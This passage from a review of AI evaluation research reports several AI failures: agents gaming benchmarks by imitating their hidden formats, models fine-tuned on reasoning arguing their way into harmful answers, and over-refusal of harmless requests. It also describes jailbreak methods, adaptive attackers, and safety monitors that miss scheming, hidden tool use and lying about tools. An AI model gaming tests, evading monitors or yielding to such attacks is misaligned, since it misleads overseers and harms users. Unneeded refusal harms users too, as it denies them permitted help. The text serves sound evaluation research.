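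They first tested the method on sycophancy, using multiple-choice questions from MMLU and altered versions in which a user asserts a wrong answer. The correct answer stays the same, so a model that switches to the user's answer has failed to generalise in the same sense as one confused by rewording. After training on 14,222 pairs of questions, three models chose the user's wrong answer 8.1% of the time on average, down from 15.4%. The offline method reduced the rate to 11.2%. Accuracy rose on questions with a wrong suggestion and stayed about the same on those without one.

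For jailbreaks, Han and colleagues trained three models on 100 harmful requests and tested them on 100 others. Existing jailbreaks succeeded 32–38% of the time before this training and 0–4% of the time after it, whether the models were trained with the new method or the offline one. They then trained a separate attacker against each defended model. This attack succeeded on about 97% of requests against models without this training, and on about 1% or fewer against those trained with the new method. The paper's figures for the offline method conflict: the results section gives an average attack success rate of 5%, while the abstract implies 13%. The new method was better on either figure, but the size of its advantage is uncertain.

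The loss of ability also depended on the training method. Sycophancy training with the offline method lowered gpt-oss-20b's scores by 15–35 points on tests of science, mathematics and instruction-following, while the new method kept them within about 7 points of the original. Offline jailbreak training reduced the same model's accuracy to single digits on all three tests. The new method preserved much more of the model's ability, though the researchers describe the result only as "substantial capability". The model trained offline also refused far more harmless requests. Its low attack success rate may therefore partly reflect its loss of ability.

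In the third experiment, the student had to learn to raise safety facts without a reminder. The teacher received the relevant fact, for example that children under two should not eat whole cherry tomatoes. Training and test questions covered different subjects. The new method led to more safety warnings than the offline method in two of three models and matched it in the third. One model, Llama-3.1-8B, also became more cautious with harmless questions.

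These results show that the same kind of training can reduce a failure on ordinary questions and a failure on harmful ones. But Han and colleagues used separate training data for each failure. To show that robustness and safety are linked, they would have to train a model only on the MMLU pairs and check whether jailbreaks also became less effective, then do the reverse.

### Better reasoning and weaker refusals

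A model can become better at generalising on ordinary tasks and less safe in the same training run. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, fine-tuned three pretrained models on 20,480 mathematics problems. The answers included long written reasoning, in which another model tried approaches, checked its work and went back after mistakes. A control version used the same problems and final solutions without this reasoning. For the largest Qwen model in the study, Qwen3-14B-Base, the results in per cent were:

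| Test | Before training | With reasoning | Final solutions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 77.8 | 95.1 | 82.4 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 37.5 | 55.1 | 40.3 |
| Science (GPQA Diamond) | 44.1 | 63.3 | 48.3 |
| Broad knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 61.8 | 74.4 | 69.1 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 64.2 | 68.9 | 71.7 |

The model was trained only on mathematics, so its gains in programming and science are successful generalisation across tasks. Training on written reasoning about a simple arithmetic game also raised the science score, to 53.0%, which suggests that the model had learned a way of working through problems as well as mathematical content. After one pass through the mathematics data, some scores outside mathematics had barely improved or had fallen, but most of them recovered during the next seven passes.

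Yet the model also became more willing to answer harmful requests. The attack success rate on HEx-PHI, a collection of such requests, rose substantially for all three models after training with reasoning. It rose much less in the control versions, so the mathematics itself probably wasn't the cause. Before training, the models often refused briefly. Afterwards, they often began with a warning, argued that the request might be educational and then gave harmful details. Ren, Wang and colleagues found arguments of this kind in 67.3% of responses after training with reasoning, 31.0% after training on solutions alone and 6.3% before training.

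They suggest that the model learned to persist when it met obstacles and treated refusal as another one. Across saved versions from the training run, the frequency of these arguments had a correlation of 0.979 with attack success. This correlation is weaker evidence than its size suggests, because these were successive versions of one model and both measures could have risen with training for separate reasons. The comparison with the control versions is more informative.

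Greater ability may explain part of the increase in harm. On HEx-PHI, an attack counted as successful only if the reply received the highest harmfulness score, and a model that reasons better may give more complete answers to any question. The models had also not had the usual instruction and safety training. The experiment therefore shows that better generalisation does not protect refusals, but not how much carefully trained refusals would have weakened.

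### Helpfulness training after safety training

In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, Plaut (2026) tested whether safe behaviour survives later training for another purpose. He used ToolEmu, a set of 144 agent tasks in which a language model simulates the tools. Most of the requests are legitimate but risky. In one, a user with a nearly full disk asks the agent to free as much space as possible, and the agent should infer that it must not delete important files. Another language model gives the result separate scores from 0 to 3 for safety and helpfulness.

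The four open models Plaut chose scored poorly for safety even before he trained them for helpfulness, although their developers had given them safety training. He had expected them to start safe and become less safe as he trained them. The models tended to act immediately without gathering information. Their safety training apparently did not carry over to agent tasks, which looks like a generalisation failure, though it may never have covered decisions of this kind.

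He therefore trained the models for safety himself, using direct preference optimisation. This method shows the model two attempts at the same task and makes it more likely to produce the better one. He then trained the safer models in the same way for helpfulness, and measured how much of the earlier gain survived:

persistence = (S_both − S_helpful) / (S_safe − S_helpful).

*S*_safe is the safety score after safety training alone, *S*_helpful the score after helpfulness training alone, and *S*_both the score after safety training followed by helpfulness training. For example, scores of 2.0, 1.0 and 1.84 respectively would give a persistence of 84%, the figure Plaut found. He tested the models on tasks absent from training and used a different scoring model from the one that had chosen the training examples, so the result doesn't depend on familiar tasks or a single scoring model.

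But the safer models also remained less helpful. Higher safety went with lower helpfulness across all the training methods, and a straight line explained 77% of the variation (R² = 0.77). Training for both at once gave results on the same line. The two goals don't have to conflict, because some attempts in the collection from which Plaut drew his training examples scored well on both, and the two scores were almost unrelated across that collection (R² = 0.01). An agent could often do well on both by gathering information and then offering the user clear options before acting, but the trained models did not learn this strategy reliably.

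Plaut contrasts his result with earlier studies of chat models, in which even training on harmless data weakened refusals. Those studies measured whether a model refused harmful requests, while his measured how carefully it carried out mostly legitimate ones. His method also discourages the model from moving far from its starting point, which in the second stage was the safety-trained version. This may have preserved the safety training, but it may also have limited how much more helpful the models could become. Ren, Wang and colleagues used ordinary fine-tuning on models without safety training, so their result doesn't conflict with Plaut's. Researchers could test whether the training method or the type of safety measured explains why Plaut's result differs from the chat-model studies. They would train copies of the same safety-trained agents with Plaut's method and with ordinary fine-tuning,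 then test both on harmful and legitimate requests.

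## Building one test suite for both

Running a robustness test and a safety test side by side on the same model does not show whether its failures are related, because each test has its own items and its own changes to the input. One test might put typos into film reviews while the other wraps requests for malware in role-play. If a model handles the typos but complies with the role-play requests, either the subject or the type of change could explain the difference. A crossed design applies both changes to both the reviews and the malware requests, so researchers can tell these explanations apart.

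### Existing suites

In *DecodingTrust*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023) compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from eight perspectives, three of which concern robustness on ordinary tasks. They altered words in those tasks and rewrote some texts in the style of Shakespeare. To test for toxic language, they used 33 system prompts (standing directions given before the conversation), including instructions to play a role or say the opposite. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on the altered tasks but was more vulnerable to jailbreaks, perhaps because it follows misleading instructions more precisely.

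This is a side-by-side suite with no common set of changes across its eight perspectives, so the apparent improvement in robustness and decline in safety may only reflect the difference between odd wording and hostile instructions. The suite was built around models from March 2023, although aiXamine still uses AdvGLUE++, one of the suite's collections of altered texts.

In *TrustLLM*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2024) also treat robustness and safety as two of six separate dimensions of trustworthiness. *Towards Trustworthy AI* (2024), a review, reports that the suite covers 16 models and more than 30 datasets, and that more useful models tended to be more trustworthy. In the conference version, Huang and colleagues (2024) add that some models mistook harmless prompts for harmful ones and did not answer. The last listed revision of *TrustLLM* dates from September 2024, but *On the Trustworthiness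 of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) uses the same six dimensions for newer tests.

Stanford's HELM Safety has no robustness tests, so it is neither side by side nor crossed. It combines five safety benchmarks and launched with results for 24 models (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024, *HELM Safety*). One of the five, HarmBench, originally wrapped its harmful requests in 16 kinds of attack, but HELM Safety gives 400 of these requests to the model directly, according to Stanford AIMS's *HarmBench* page. The original SimpleSafetyTests used two system prompts, while Stanford AIMS's *SimpleSafetyTests* page lists HELM's version as using none. These changes make models easier to compare but remove the variation that a crossed suite needs.

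Scores on four of HELM Safety's five benchmarks are also close to the maximum. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) lists results for six models, including GPT-5 and Grok-4. All six scored at least 0.92 on each of these four benchmarks, but their HarmBench scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.98, so the differences in their averages come mostly from HarmBench. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) found that 67 of 77 models scored above 0.95 on Anthropic Red Team, one of these four. HELM has been in maintenance mode since June 2026, with no new evaluations planned, according to systems-analysis.ru's *HELM Benchmark* page.

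Items that nearly every model passes are of little use for ranking models, but they make a good starting point for a crossed suite. If a model refuses 98% of plain harmful requests, the suite can measure even a large drop in refusals when the form of those requests changes.

*TRUSTVIS* (2025) criticises the practice of testing safety and robustness separately, and applies adversarial changes to safety prompts. SG-Bench also varies the form of harmful requests. Both cover only half of a crossed design, which would also apply the same changes to ordinary tasks.

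Ren, Nakov and Naseem (2025) come closest to a complete design in *DUAL-Bench*, which tests 18 models that accept images. They wrote 1,200 harmful instructions, made a harmless version of each by replacing the dangerous words, and turned all of them into pictures of text. Each picture comes in an original version and five variants: a photographic background, a noisy background, a rotation, smaller type and a translation. The model receives the picture with the prompt "Describe the image."

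GPT-4.1 refused to describe 70.4% of the harmful pictures and 0.6% of the harmless ones. A noisy background raised its refusal rate on the harmful pictures to 82%. Qwen-2.5-VL-32B gave direct answers to 80% of the harmful pictures, but to 61% when the text was translated into Chinese. The harmless pictures go through the same changes, so they can show whether a model has trouble with Chinese text or becomes more cautious about harm in Chinese.

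Describing a picture is a harmless task, so Ren, Nakov and Naseem count a refusal in *DUAL-Bench* as over-refusal. The benchmark therefore doesn't test whether a model carries out a harmful request. It also has no multi-turn conversations, agents or ordinary tasks such as arithmetic.

### Four kinds of item in five forms

A crossed suite for the question here needs four kinds of item. These are invented examples:

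| Kind of item | Example | Good outcome | Bad outcome | No useful response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary task | Add a 12% tip to a restaurant bill | The right total | A wrong total | No total |
| Harmless request that looks harmful | How do I kill a program that has frozen? | Explains how | Refuses | A garbled or irrelevant reply |
| Harmful request | How do I read my neighbour's email in secret? | Refuses, or helps only with something harmless | Gives usable steps | Agrees, but gives nothing usable |
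| Agent decision | "Free up space on this disk", when one folder holds the only copy of the family photos | Asks first, or deletes only temporary files | Deletes the photos | Opens the wrong folder and stops |

Every item appears in five forms: original, reworded, reformatted, translated and multi-turn. Asking for each answer as a table is one way to reformat the bill and the email request. In the multi-turn form of the bill, the user lists the dishes in one message, gives the tip in the next and then asks for the total. For the email request, the user would name the account first, then say whose it is, then ask for the steps.

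The same procedure has to produce the changes for all four kinds. If one person writes careful paraphrases of arithmetic questions while another looks for phrases that get past refusals, the suite isn't really crossed. People should also check that each version keeps its meaning. If one version fails, the whole item has to be removed so that the five forms still contain the same items.

Agent decisions need an extra rule about which parts of the item to change. Translating the user's instruction but not the screen leaves the item in two languages, a mismatch that an ordinary question doesn't have. The suite could translate both, or include the mismatch as a separate form. Jailbreak templates can be another form, provided that they are also applied to the ordinary tasks. Any loss of accuracy on those tasks would show how much the template itself disrupts the model.

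With 200 items of each kind, the suite has 800 items and 4,000 prompts. Five versions of a bill still count as one item. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) applies a similar rule to its benchmarks, counting scenarios rather than rows when a template generates many rows from one scenario.

### Checking comprehension and scoring the replies

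The most direct comprehension check is to show the model a prompt in a separate conversation and ask which of four plain descriptions matches it. A cautious model may refuse to do this for a harmful request, so each harmful request also needs a harmless counterpart with similar vocabulary and structure. Stanford AIMS's *XSTest* page describes a similar pairing of harmless prompts with unsafe lookalikes.

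A test suite needs to check that each model can read the test material, as well as that the material is legible. Ren, Nakov and Naseem ran a text-recognition program on their pictures, and it produced a direct answer for 99% of them. This shows that the text was legible, but some of the 18 models may still have been unable to read it.

Before accepting a benchmark, Chen and colleagues read about 25 of its examples and 25 of a model's replies to confirm that the replies showed the intended behaviour and not confusion about the task. They also required the untrained model to score above 0.05, because a score near zero might mean that it lacked the necessary ability. Their upper limit of 0.9 left room for scores to improve, but it makes less sense for a crossed suite, which must leave room for scores to fall.

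The model should answer every prompt, including the originals, several times. Five runs would produce 20,000 replies and show how much of each flip rate comes from variation between runs.

Each reply gets exactly one of the three outcomes in the table. The labels in *DUAL-Bench* overlap, which makes the results harder to interpret. GPT-5-Nano gave direct answers to 85.5% of the harmful pictures and refused the other 14.5%, but 12.9% of its replies also counted as "safe completion", meaning that it described the picture and warned about the harm. Each of these must therefore also count as a refusal or a direct answer, an overlap that Ren, Nakov and Naseem acknowledge. A crossed suite should report the shares of all three outcomes, along with conditional safety.

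### Choosing held-out items

Developers can train on any item they have seen, so part of the suite has to stay hidden. A model can pass hidden items that closely resemble the public ones without having learned anything general, but items that differ too much may test a different failure.

Chen and colleagues faced this problem when they had AI agents train small models to reduce ten failures, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks. The agents knew which benchmarks they had to improve on. For each failure, the researchers kept one more benchmark hidden, which had to test the same mechanism in a different setting. Lying under pressure and lying on instruction, for example, are not fair hidden tests of each other, because they have different mechanisms and a repair for one might not help with the other.

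The hidden benchmarks changed the setting in three ways:

- A new scenario. For power seeking, the hidden part consisted of text-adventure games from the same collection that the agents had not worked with.
- A new domain. For hallucination (claims that the source material doesn't support), it came from a separate dataset about whether summaries are consistent with their sources.
- A new format. Prompt injection hides an instruction in material that the model is processing, and the hidden test moved this problem to an agent with tools.

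Suppose a crossed suite finds that a model refuses requests for help with burglary in English but grants them in Portuguese. Hidden items in Portuguese could ask for help with a different burglary, ask how to make an illegal drug, or ask an agent to order the burglary tools. All three share the suspected mechanism, harmful requests in a language that safety training did not cover. Demanding a cheerful opening in English would instead test competing objectives. Hidden items in Swahili would test whether a repair for Portuguese also helps in other languages.

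For all ten failures, the agents' highest-scoring method did better than the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. Improvements from training against only one benchmark did not generalise. The researchers then used the hidden scores to decide which method to test further, so those scores were no longer an independent test of the chosen method. For the final test, they used Petri, an auditing tool in which one model invents new scenarios and questions another. The hidden part of a test suite also stops being an independent test if developers keep using it to choose between versions of a model.

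Chen and colleagues also found cheating in 39 of the agents' 1,601 attempts. In ten of these, the agent built training data that imitated a benchmark's format, so the hidden formats should stay secret too.

A weakness of the rule about mechanisms is that researchers must already have a theory of why the model fails. The crossed results can suggest a theory, but if it is wrong, researchers need new hidden items.

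### Making sure the inputs are unfamiliar

Outsiders rarely know what a commercial model has seen in training. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues avoided this problem in their 2026 benchmark, MOOD, by training their own safety monitors. These are models that read conversations and flag unsafe ones. The training set has 85,164 conversations labelled safe or unsafe and leaves out seven kinds of failure. Another model checked samples of the training set for those failures. It usually found matches in less than 1% of the conversations, and most of these were false positives.

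The benchmark's test sets contain the missing failures. A monitor built on Google's Gemma 2 9B, set to flag 1% of familiar safe conversations, caught these shares of them:

| Failure | Conversations | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 583 | 46.3% |
| Lying about tools that are missing or did not work | 1,458 | 0.6% |
| Hiding the use of tools | 1,488 | 2.8% |
| Insecure code | 1,998 | 0.0% |
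| Scheming | 1,006 | 37.1% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 2,203 | 49.9% |
| Trying to control the user | 1,499 | 82.7% |

These seven shares average 31.3%, while the monitor caught 90.8% of familiar unsafe conversations. The paper gives an average of 38.8% because it includes the familiar conversations. The first four sets have unfamiliar prompts, and the last three have familiar prompts but unfamiliar replies. This division would also be useful in a crossed suite, because changing the user's wording does not test whether a monitor detects a new kind of bad reply.

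More varied training data helped monitors catch some failures but not others. A monitor based on the smaller Gemma 2 2B and trained on the six failures other than scheming caught 70% of the scheming conversations. Six monitors each trained on one of those failures caught 36% between them. For jailbreaks, the combined training gave no advantage (44% against 46%).

MOOD also contains 500 harmless conversations in Swahili. Adding a detector that measures how far a conversation lies from the training data raised the 9B monitor's average for the seven unfamiliar failures from 31.3% to 38.1%, but the combined system flagged 98.4% of the Swahili conversations. When the detector's training data included 20 harmless Swahili examples, that share fell to 7.6%. In a crossed suite, harmless lookalikes in every form would similarly show when a model refuses a request simply because its form is unusual.

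MOOD tests monitors rather than the models they judge, and it does not apply the same changes to ordinary tasks. But researchers could use its method to train small models for a crossed suite. They might leave Portuguese out of one model's safety data, out of a second model's data for ordinary tasks, and out of both for a third. If gaps in the training data explain the failures, the first model's failures in Portuguese should mainly be harmful requests it does not refuse, and the second's should mainly be wrong answers on ordinary tasks.

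### A worked example

Suppose translation has this effect on an invented model, with 200 items in each cell:

| Measure | Original | Translated | Fall in points | Fall in log odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers to ordinary tasks | 90% | 84% | 6 | 0.54 |
| Refusals of harmful requests | 98% | 71% | 27 | 3.00 |

If *p* is the share of good outcomes, the log odds are

ln(p / (1 − p)).

For the ordinary tasks, the log-odds of a right answer fall from ln(0.90/0.10), or 2.20, to ln(0.84/0.16), or 1.66. For the harmful requests, the log-odds of a refusal fall from ln(0.98/0.02), or 3.89, to ln(0.71/0.29), or 0.90. The model goes from 9 right answers per wrong one to about 5, and from 49 refusals per failure to refuse to about 2.4.

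Both scales show a much larger fall in refusals here, but they don't always agree. If accuracy fell from 60% to 50% and refusals from 99% to 95%, accuracy would fall more in points (10 against 4), but refusals would fall more in log odds (1.65 against 0.41). Points show how many more failures users will encounter. Log odds are often better for comparing scores that start at different levels, since a fall from 99% to 95% means five times as many failures. The suite's designers should report both and decide beforehand which one they will base their conclusion on.

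The choice between percentage points and log odds affects how one reads *DUAL-Bench*, which concludes that models with higher refusal rates are less stable. The noisy background changed GPT-4.1's refusal rate by about 12 points, or 0.65 in log odds. GPT-5 gave direct answers to 97% of the harmful pictures, and a five-point fall from there would be a larger change in log odds, about 1.0.

The 71% refusal rate has a sampling error of

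1.96 × √(0.71 × 0.29 / 200) = 0.063,

or about ±6 points at the usual 95% confidence level. The fall of 27 points is too large for sampling error to explain. The fall of 6 points is less certain. If the originals and translations were separate samples, its margin would be nearly ±7, and it could be zero.

But both cells contain the same 200 tasks, which allows a more sensitive comparison. Suppose translation turns 18 right answers wrong and 6 wrong answers right, so accuracy falls by 6 points. By McNemar's test, the probability of a split at least this uneven would be about 1% to 2% if translation had no real effect. If the numbers are 26 and 14, accuracy falls by the same amount, but the probability is about 6%. The published results therefore have to include individual tasks as well as averages.

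Chen and colleagues' check for lost ability shows how much a less sensitive comparison can miss. They rejected a training method only if the trained model's whole confidence interval on an ability test lay below the original model's. With 200 to 300 questions per test, this could miss falls smaller than about 11 to 13 points. In five of the ten main runs, the score for following instructions fell by 9.5 to 12 points and the method still passed.

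The log odds for refusals have a different weakness, because the original 98% depends on only four failures. With two failures the fall in log odds would have been 3.70, and with eight it would have been 2.28. Both are far above 0.54, so the comparison holds, but the figure of 3.00 is only a rough estimate.

These margins account only for the uncertainty from the choice of items. Testing 200 requests in one translator's Portuguese doesn't show what happens in other languages, or even with another translator. A suite with four kinds of item and four changed forms also makes 16 comparisons with the originals. On average, about one of them would look significant at the 5% level even if no change had any effect, so researchers should name the comparisons that matter before they see the results.

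A lower refusal rate also doesn't measure how much harm increased. The model failed to refuse 58 of the translated requests. If it gave usable help on 50 of them and nonsense on the other 8, conditional safety is 142 / (142 + 50), or 74%. If it gave usable help on 8 and nonsense on 50, conditional safety is 95%, and the main problem is probably comprehension.

The harmless lookalikes help to explain why the model refuses fewer harmful requests in translation. Suppose it refused 12% of the lookalikes in English and 1% in translation. That fall of 2.6 in log odds is close to the 3.00 for harmful requests, so the model may have become less inclined to refuse anything in that language. If it still refuses 12% of the lookalikes in translation, it has become worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

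### Reading the results

The pattern across ordinary tasks and safety items suggests what to investigate next:

| Effect of the change | First suspicion | Further test |
|---|---|---|
| Both ability and refusal fall | The model no longer understands the input | Compare only the items whose harmless twins it handled correctly |
| Only refusal falls | Safety training did not carry over to this form | Convert the request back to a familiar form, then train on refusals in the new form and test other kinds of harm |
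| Only ability falls | The model is harmless because it can't do the task | Supply the missing ability and see whether harm appears |
| Neither changes, but harm persists | The model has a stable harmful tendency | Supply missing facts, repeat the runs and vary the circumstances |

The worked example lies between the first two rows, because accuracy fell slightly and refusals fell a lot. Suppose the model handled 180 of the 200 harmless twins correctly in translation and refused 128 of the 180 matching harmful requests. The refusal rate is still 71%, so lost comprehension doesn't explain the missing refusals. If it instead handled only 140 twins correctly and refused 134 of the matching requests, or 96%, lost comprehension would explain most of the fall. This could happen even with 84% accuracy on ordinary tasks, because words for weapons and drugs may be harder for the model in that language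 than words for restaurant bills.

If only refusal falls, the cause may be a gap in coverage or competing objectives. A request for a table, for instance, includes an instruction that the model can't follow by refusing. Researchers can test for competing objectives by adding a sentence that allows the model to refuse in plain text. If refusals return, the table instruction probably caused the drop. If they don't, a gap in coverage becomes more likely, and training on refusals in the new form should help even with kinds of harm absent from the added data. The harmless lookalikes have to go through the same test, since extra training can make a model refuse everything in that form.

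When only ability falls, researchers should first check whether the share of useless replies to the safety items has risen. If it has, they can give the model a glossary or a text description of the screen, or repeat the test with a stronger version of the model. New harmful replies would mean that the model had seemed safer than it was because it couldn't understand or carry out the requests. If the model still refuses once it understands the request, its refusals have generalised better than its skills.

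The fourth row shows up only in the absolute scores. The model that always recommended an adult dose of a painkiller for a small child, for example, may lack information about the correct dose. Researchers can put that dose in the prompt and ask again. If the advice becomes safe, the missing information was the cause. If it doesn't, they can vary the drug, the person asking and the incentives in the scenario to see how widely the tendency extends.

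## Where a combined test suite gives wrong answers

A crossed design cannot guarantee that the test items measure what their names suggest, or that the model behaves in the test as it does in use. Even a correctly designed suite can therefore make an unsafe model look safe, or show a difference between answers and refusals that doesn't exist.

### One name for several behaviours

A crossed suite produces one refusal rate for harmful requests in each form. Treating this rate as a measure of a single property assumes that a model that refuses one kind of harmful request will tend to refuse the others. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, using the HELM Safety results for 81 models.

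The analysis started with the four HELM Safety datasets that might measure a general tendency to refuse. On three of them, average pass rates were between 92% and 94%, so the results varied too little to analyse. That left HarmBench, with a pass rate of 67%. Its 398 usable items consist of 199 plain harmful requests, 99 requests set in a longer scenario and 100 requests to reproduce copyrighted text.

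The researchers compared statistical models with one refusal trait and with several. In the general form, the probability that model *m* passes item *j* is

P(pass) = σ(Σₖ aⱼₖ(θₘₖ − bⱼₖ)),

where *k* runs over the traits. With one trait, this is the two-parameter model that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used. In the three-trait version, each of the three types of request depends on a trait of its own. Stewart and colleagues fitted each version to 80% of the responses and used it to predict the rest. The best version with one trait gave the actual outcomes a typical probability of 72%, and the version with three traits gave them 77% (geometric averages, calculated from the published log-losses of 0.322 and 0.258). Seven traits, one for each subject, did about as well as three. The audit therefore rejects a single trait but doesn't establish how many there are.

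Copyright accounts for much of the separation. The traits for plain requests and for scenarios correlated with each other at 0.785, while copyright correlated with them at 0.451 and 0.603. Stewart and colleagues point out that reproducing a protected text depends mostly on whether the model memorised it. A model that never learned a song's lyrics passes the item without refusing, which is another harmless result that comes from inability.

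Without the copyright items, the two-trait model still predicted better than the one-trait model, but it raised the typical probability by only about one percentage point. Even that small gap may partly reflect the fitting procedure, because on the full set this type of one-trait model predicted worse than a simpler special case of itself. The evidence for scoring copyright separately is therefore much stronger than the evidence for scoring plain requests and scenarios separately.

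Mixing the types can also create apparent differences between developers. When the researchers matched 21 OpenAI models and 11 Anthropic models on overall refusal, the two groups still differed on 13 items by more than chance would explain. When they matched the models within each type, only one such item remained. They warn that matching within each type may also hide real differences, and that the results depend on two judge models and on counting only a perfect score from both as a pass.

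The best remedy is to report each type of harm separately and to combine them only if they change together. Separate reporting needs more test items. If a suite divides its 200 harmful requests equally among four types, the margin of error on a 71% refusal rate grows from about ±6 points to ±13.

### Judges, thresholds and reference answers

Most suites use a language model as a judge to decide whether a reply is harmful. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, compared two widely used judges on about 5.3 million replies from 25 models under ten kinds of attack. The HarmBench judge consistently gave higher attack success rates than StrongREJECT's judge, which has a stricter definition of success. The gap varied, reaching 25 percentage points for some attacks and 24 for some models, so the choice of judge can change how attacks or models compare.

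An automatic judge's errors can also create an apparent difference in safety between two models. Beyer and colleagues re-examined OpenAI's comparison of its o1 model with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 313 harmful requests. The judge rated about 87.5% of o1's replies safe and about 78.9% of Claude's, a gap that chance would rarely produce (p ≈ 0.004). When people checked the replies, they found that the judge had underestimated the safety of both models, but Claude's by more. Their figures were 92% and 90%, a gap that chance could easily produce (p ≈ 0.38).

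In a crossed suite, the main danger is a judge that makes more mistakes in one form than in another. If *p* is the true share of harmful replies, *t* the share of harmful replies that the judge catches and *u* the share of safe replies that it wrongly calls harmful, then

reported share = t · p + u · (1 − p).

Suppose 10% of a model's replies are harmful in both English and Portuguese, and the judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless replies (*u*) in both. If the judge catches 90% of the harmful replies in English but only 60% in Portuguese, it reports harmful rates of 10.8% in English and 7.8% in Portuguese. The model then looks safer in Portuguese, although it is equally harmful in both languages. Such a gap is realistic because, as Beyer and colleagues note, developers mostly train and test judges on English.

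They recommend having people check a sample of about 100 replies for any new attack or defence. A crossed suite needs such a sample for every combination of item and form. Each sample gives estimates of *t* and *u*, which researchers can use to calculate the true share as (reported − u) / (t − u). In the example, this gives 10% for both languages. With only 100 replies, few of them harmful, the estimate of *t* will be rough, so the sample should include extra replies for which the judge's verdict was uncertain.

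Thresholds cause a similar problem. Beyer and colleagues counted an attack as successful if its StrongREJECT score was above 0.5. If translation makes a harmful reply slightly vaguer, its score might fall from 0.55 to 0.45, and the suite would record a change from harmful to safe. Researchers can guard against this by reporting results at several thresholds. An effect that appears at only one threshold is probably too small to matter.

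Ordinary tasks have reference answers, and some of those are wrong. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, looked for wrong answers in seven benchmarks by checking whether stronger models agreed with the reference more often than weaker ones. Their model of agreement is

P(agreement) = c + (d − c) · σ(a(θ − b)),

where *c* allows for guessing and *d* is the rate of agreement that the strongest possible model would approach. They fitted each item twice, with *d* fixed at 1 and at 0. If the second fit was better, agreement fell as ability rose, and they flagged the item.

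This method flagged 874 items, about 5% of those analysed. Of these, 81% had a wrong reference answer or no single right one, compared with 3% of the other items. One wrong reference answer, about business etiquette in Japan, was that women are expected to take the lead in meetings. Some errors came from mechanical labelling rules, and others were copied from older benchmarks. The safety items, which ask a model to choose the best of several replies, were flagged at similar rates, 4% to 7%.

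If 5% of the reference answers were wrong, 10 of the 200 ordinary tasks in a crossed suite would be affected. In the worked example, translation reduced the number of right answers by only 12. A wrong reference answer also reverses the direction of a flip, because a model that changes from the right answer to the wrong one in the reference appears to improve. The suite derives all five forms of a task from one original, so the error appears in all five.

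Land and Bikel recommend that people review the flagged items and that benchmark maintainers repeat the analysis as stronger models appear. They used GPT-5.4 to decide which flagged items were wrong, so those decisions are not independent of the answers strong models tend to give. The method can also fail on safety items. If capable models share a harmful tendency, such as flattering the user, their answers will differ from the correct label, and the method will flag the label instead of the models.

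### Rewordings that change the request

Generating a variant of a prompt sometimes changes the right response, so a model that responds differently to the variant is not always wrong. In the manual check of *SAGE*, only 86.6% of the variants of ordinary questions were sound. At that rate, about 27 of 200 translated requests would be unsound.

In the worked example, the model refused 98% of the original harmful requests and 71% of the translations (142 of 200). Suppose translation errors had made 27 of the 200 requests harmless, as when the request about hot-wiring a car became one about warming it, and the model rightly answered all 27. It would then have refused 142 of the 173 translations that were still harmful, or 82%. Translation errors would account for about 11 points of the 27-point drop that the suite counts as weak safety training.

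Even an accurate rewording can change how much harm an answer would do, as when a past-tense request comes from a historian. A translation can also suggest that the user lives under different laws. Beyer and colleagues found that AdvBench includes questions about drug-related conduct that is illegal only in some jurisdictions. They also criticise a supposedly harmless prompt that asks for an email resembling a phishing attempt so that the user can learn the warning signs. A developer could reasonably want its model to refuse this request, whereas everyone can agree that a question about popping a balloon deserves an answer.

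Translating a request back into the original language catches changes of meaning, but not changes in the right response. A better check is to have people who have not seen the original read each version and write down what the user is asking for and what a good reply would contain. If their descriptions of two versions differ, the pair does not belong in the suite. This check is expensive because it needs fluent speakers of every language.

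Some disagreement will remain, because there is no universal standard of harm. Beyer and colleagues suggest limiting such datasets to content that most or all developers consider harmful. This makes comparisons between models fairer, but leaves out the borderline requests where Larsen thought responses were most likely to vary. A suite could keep those requests in a separate group and report how often the human reviewers disagreed about them.

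### Fixed items and adaptive attackers

A fixed suite gives every model the same prompts. This makes models comparable, but an attacker can try something, read the refusal and change the next attempt to suit that model. If *f*(*x*) is the probability that the model gives a harmful reply to prompt *x*, the suite and the attacker are concerned with different quantities:

suite: average of f(x) over the test prompts
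attacker: maximum of f(x) over all the prompts the attacker can find.

If a model gives no harmful reply to 1,000 randomly chosen prompts, its average failure rate on prompts of that kind is probably below about 0.3%. Its failure rate on the worst prompt could still be 100%. For example, if one prompt in a million always produces a harmful reply and the others never do, the average is 0.0001%. If a prompt in the suite fails, the maximum failure rate is at least as high as the rate for that prompt, but no number of passes can show that the maximum is below 100%.

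The attackers that Han and colleagues trained succeeded against undefended models nearly three times as often as existing jailbreaks. Defences can be too specific to familiar attacks. Beyer and colleagues describe R2D2, a model whose developers trained it against GCG, the attack that adds an optimised string of characters to the request. R2D2 also resisted other attacks that try to make the model begin its reply with the same words, but it remained vulnerable to PAIR, in which another language model rewrites the whole request.

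The remedy is to add an adaptive test with a fixed budget and report how success grows with the number of attempts. The budget matters because methods differ greatly in how many times they run the tested model. PAIR needs at most 60 replies from it for each request, while GCG with its usual settings runs it 256,000 times. The suite should also use the same search to find harmless rewordings that make the model get ordinary tasks wrong. Otherwise it would compare refusals under attack with answers under normal conditions.

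An adaptive test still doesn't give an upper limit on the attack success rate, because another attacker might do better. Trivial implementation errors can also lower the measured rate. When Beyer and colleagues ran GCG against Llama 2 for 250 steps, the attack succeeded 63% of the time with one invisible space character handled incorrectly and 91% with it handled correctly.

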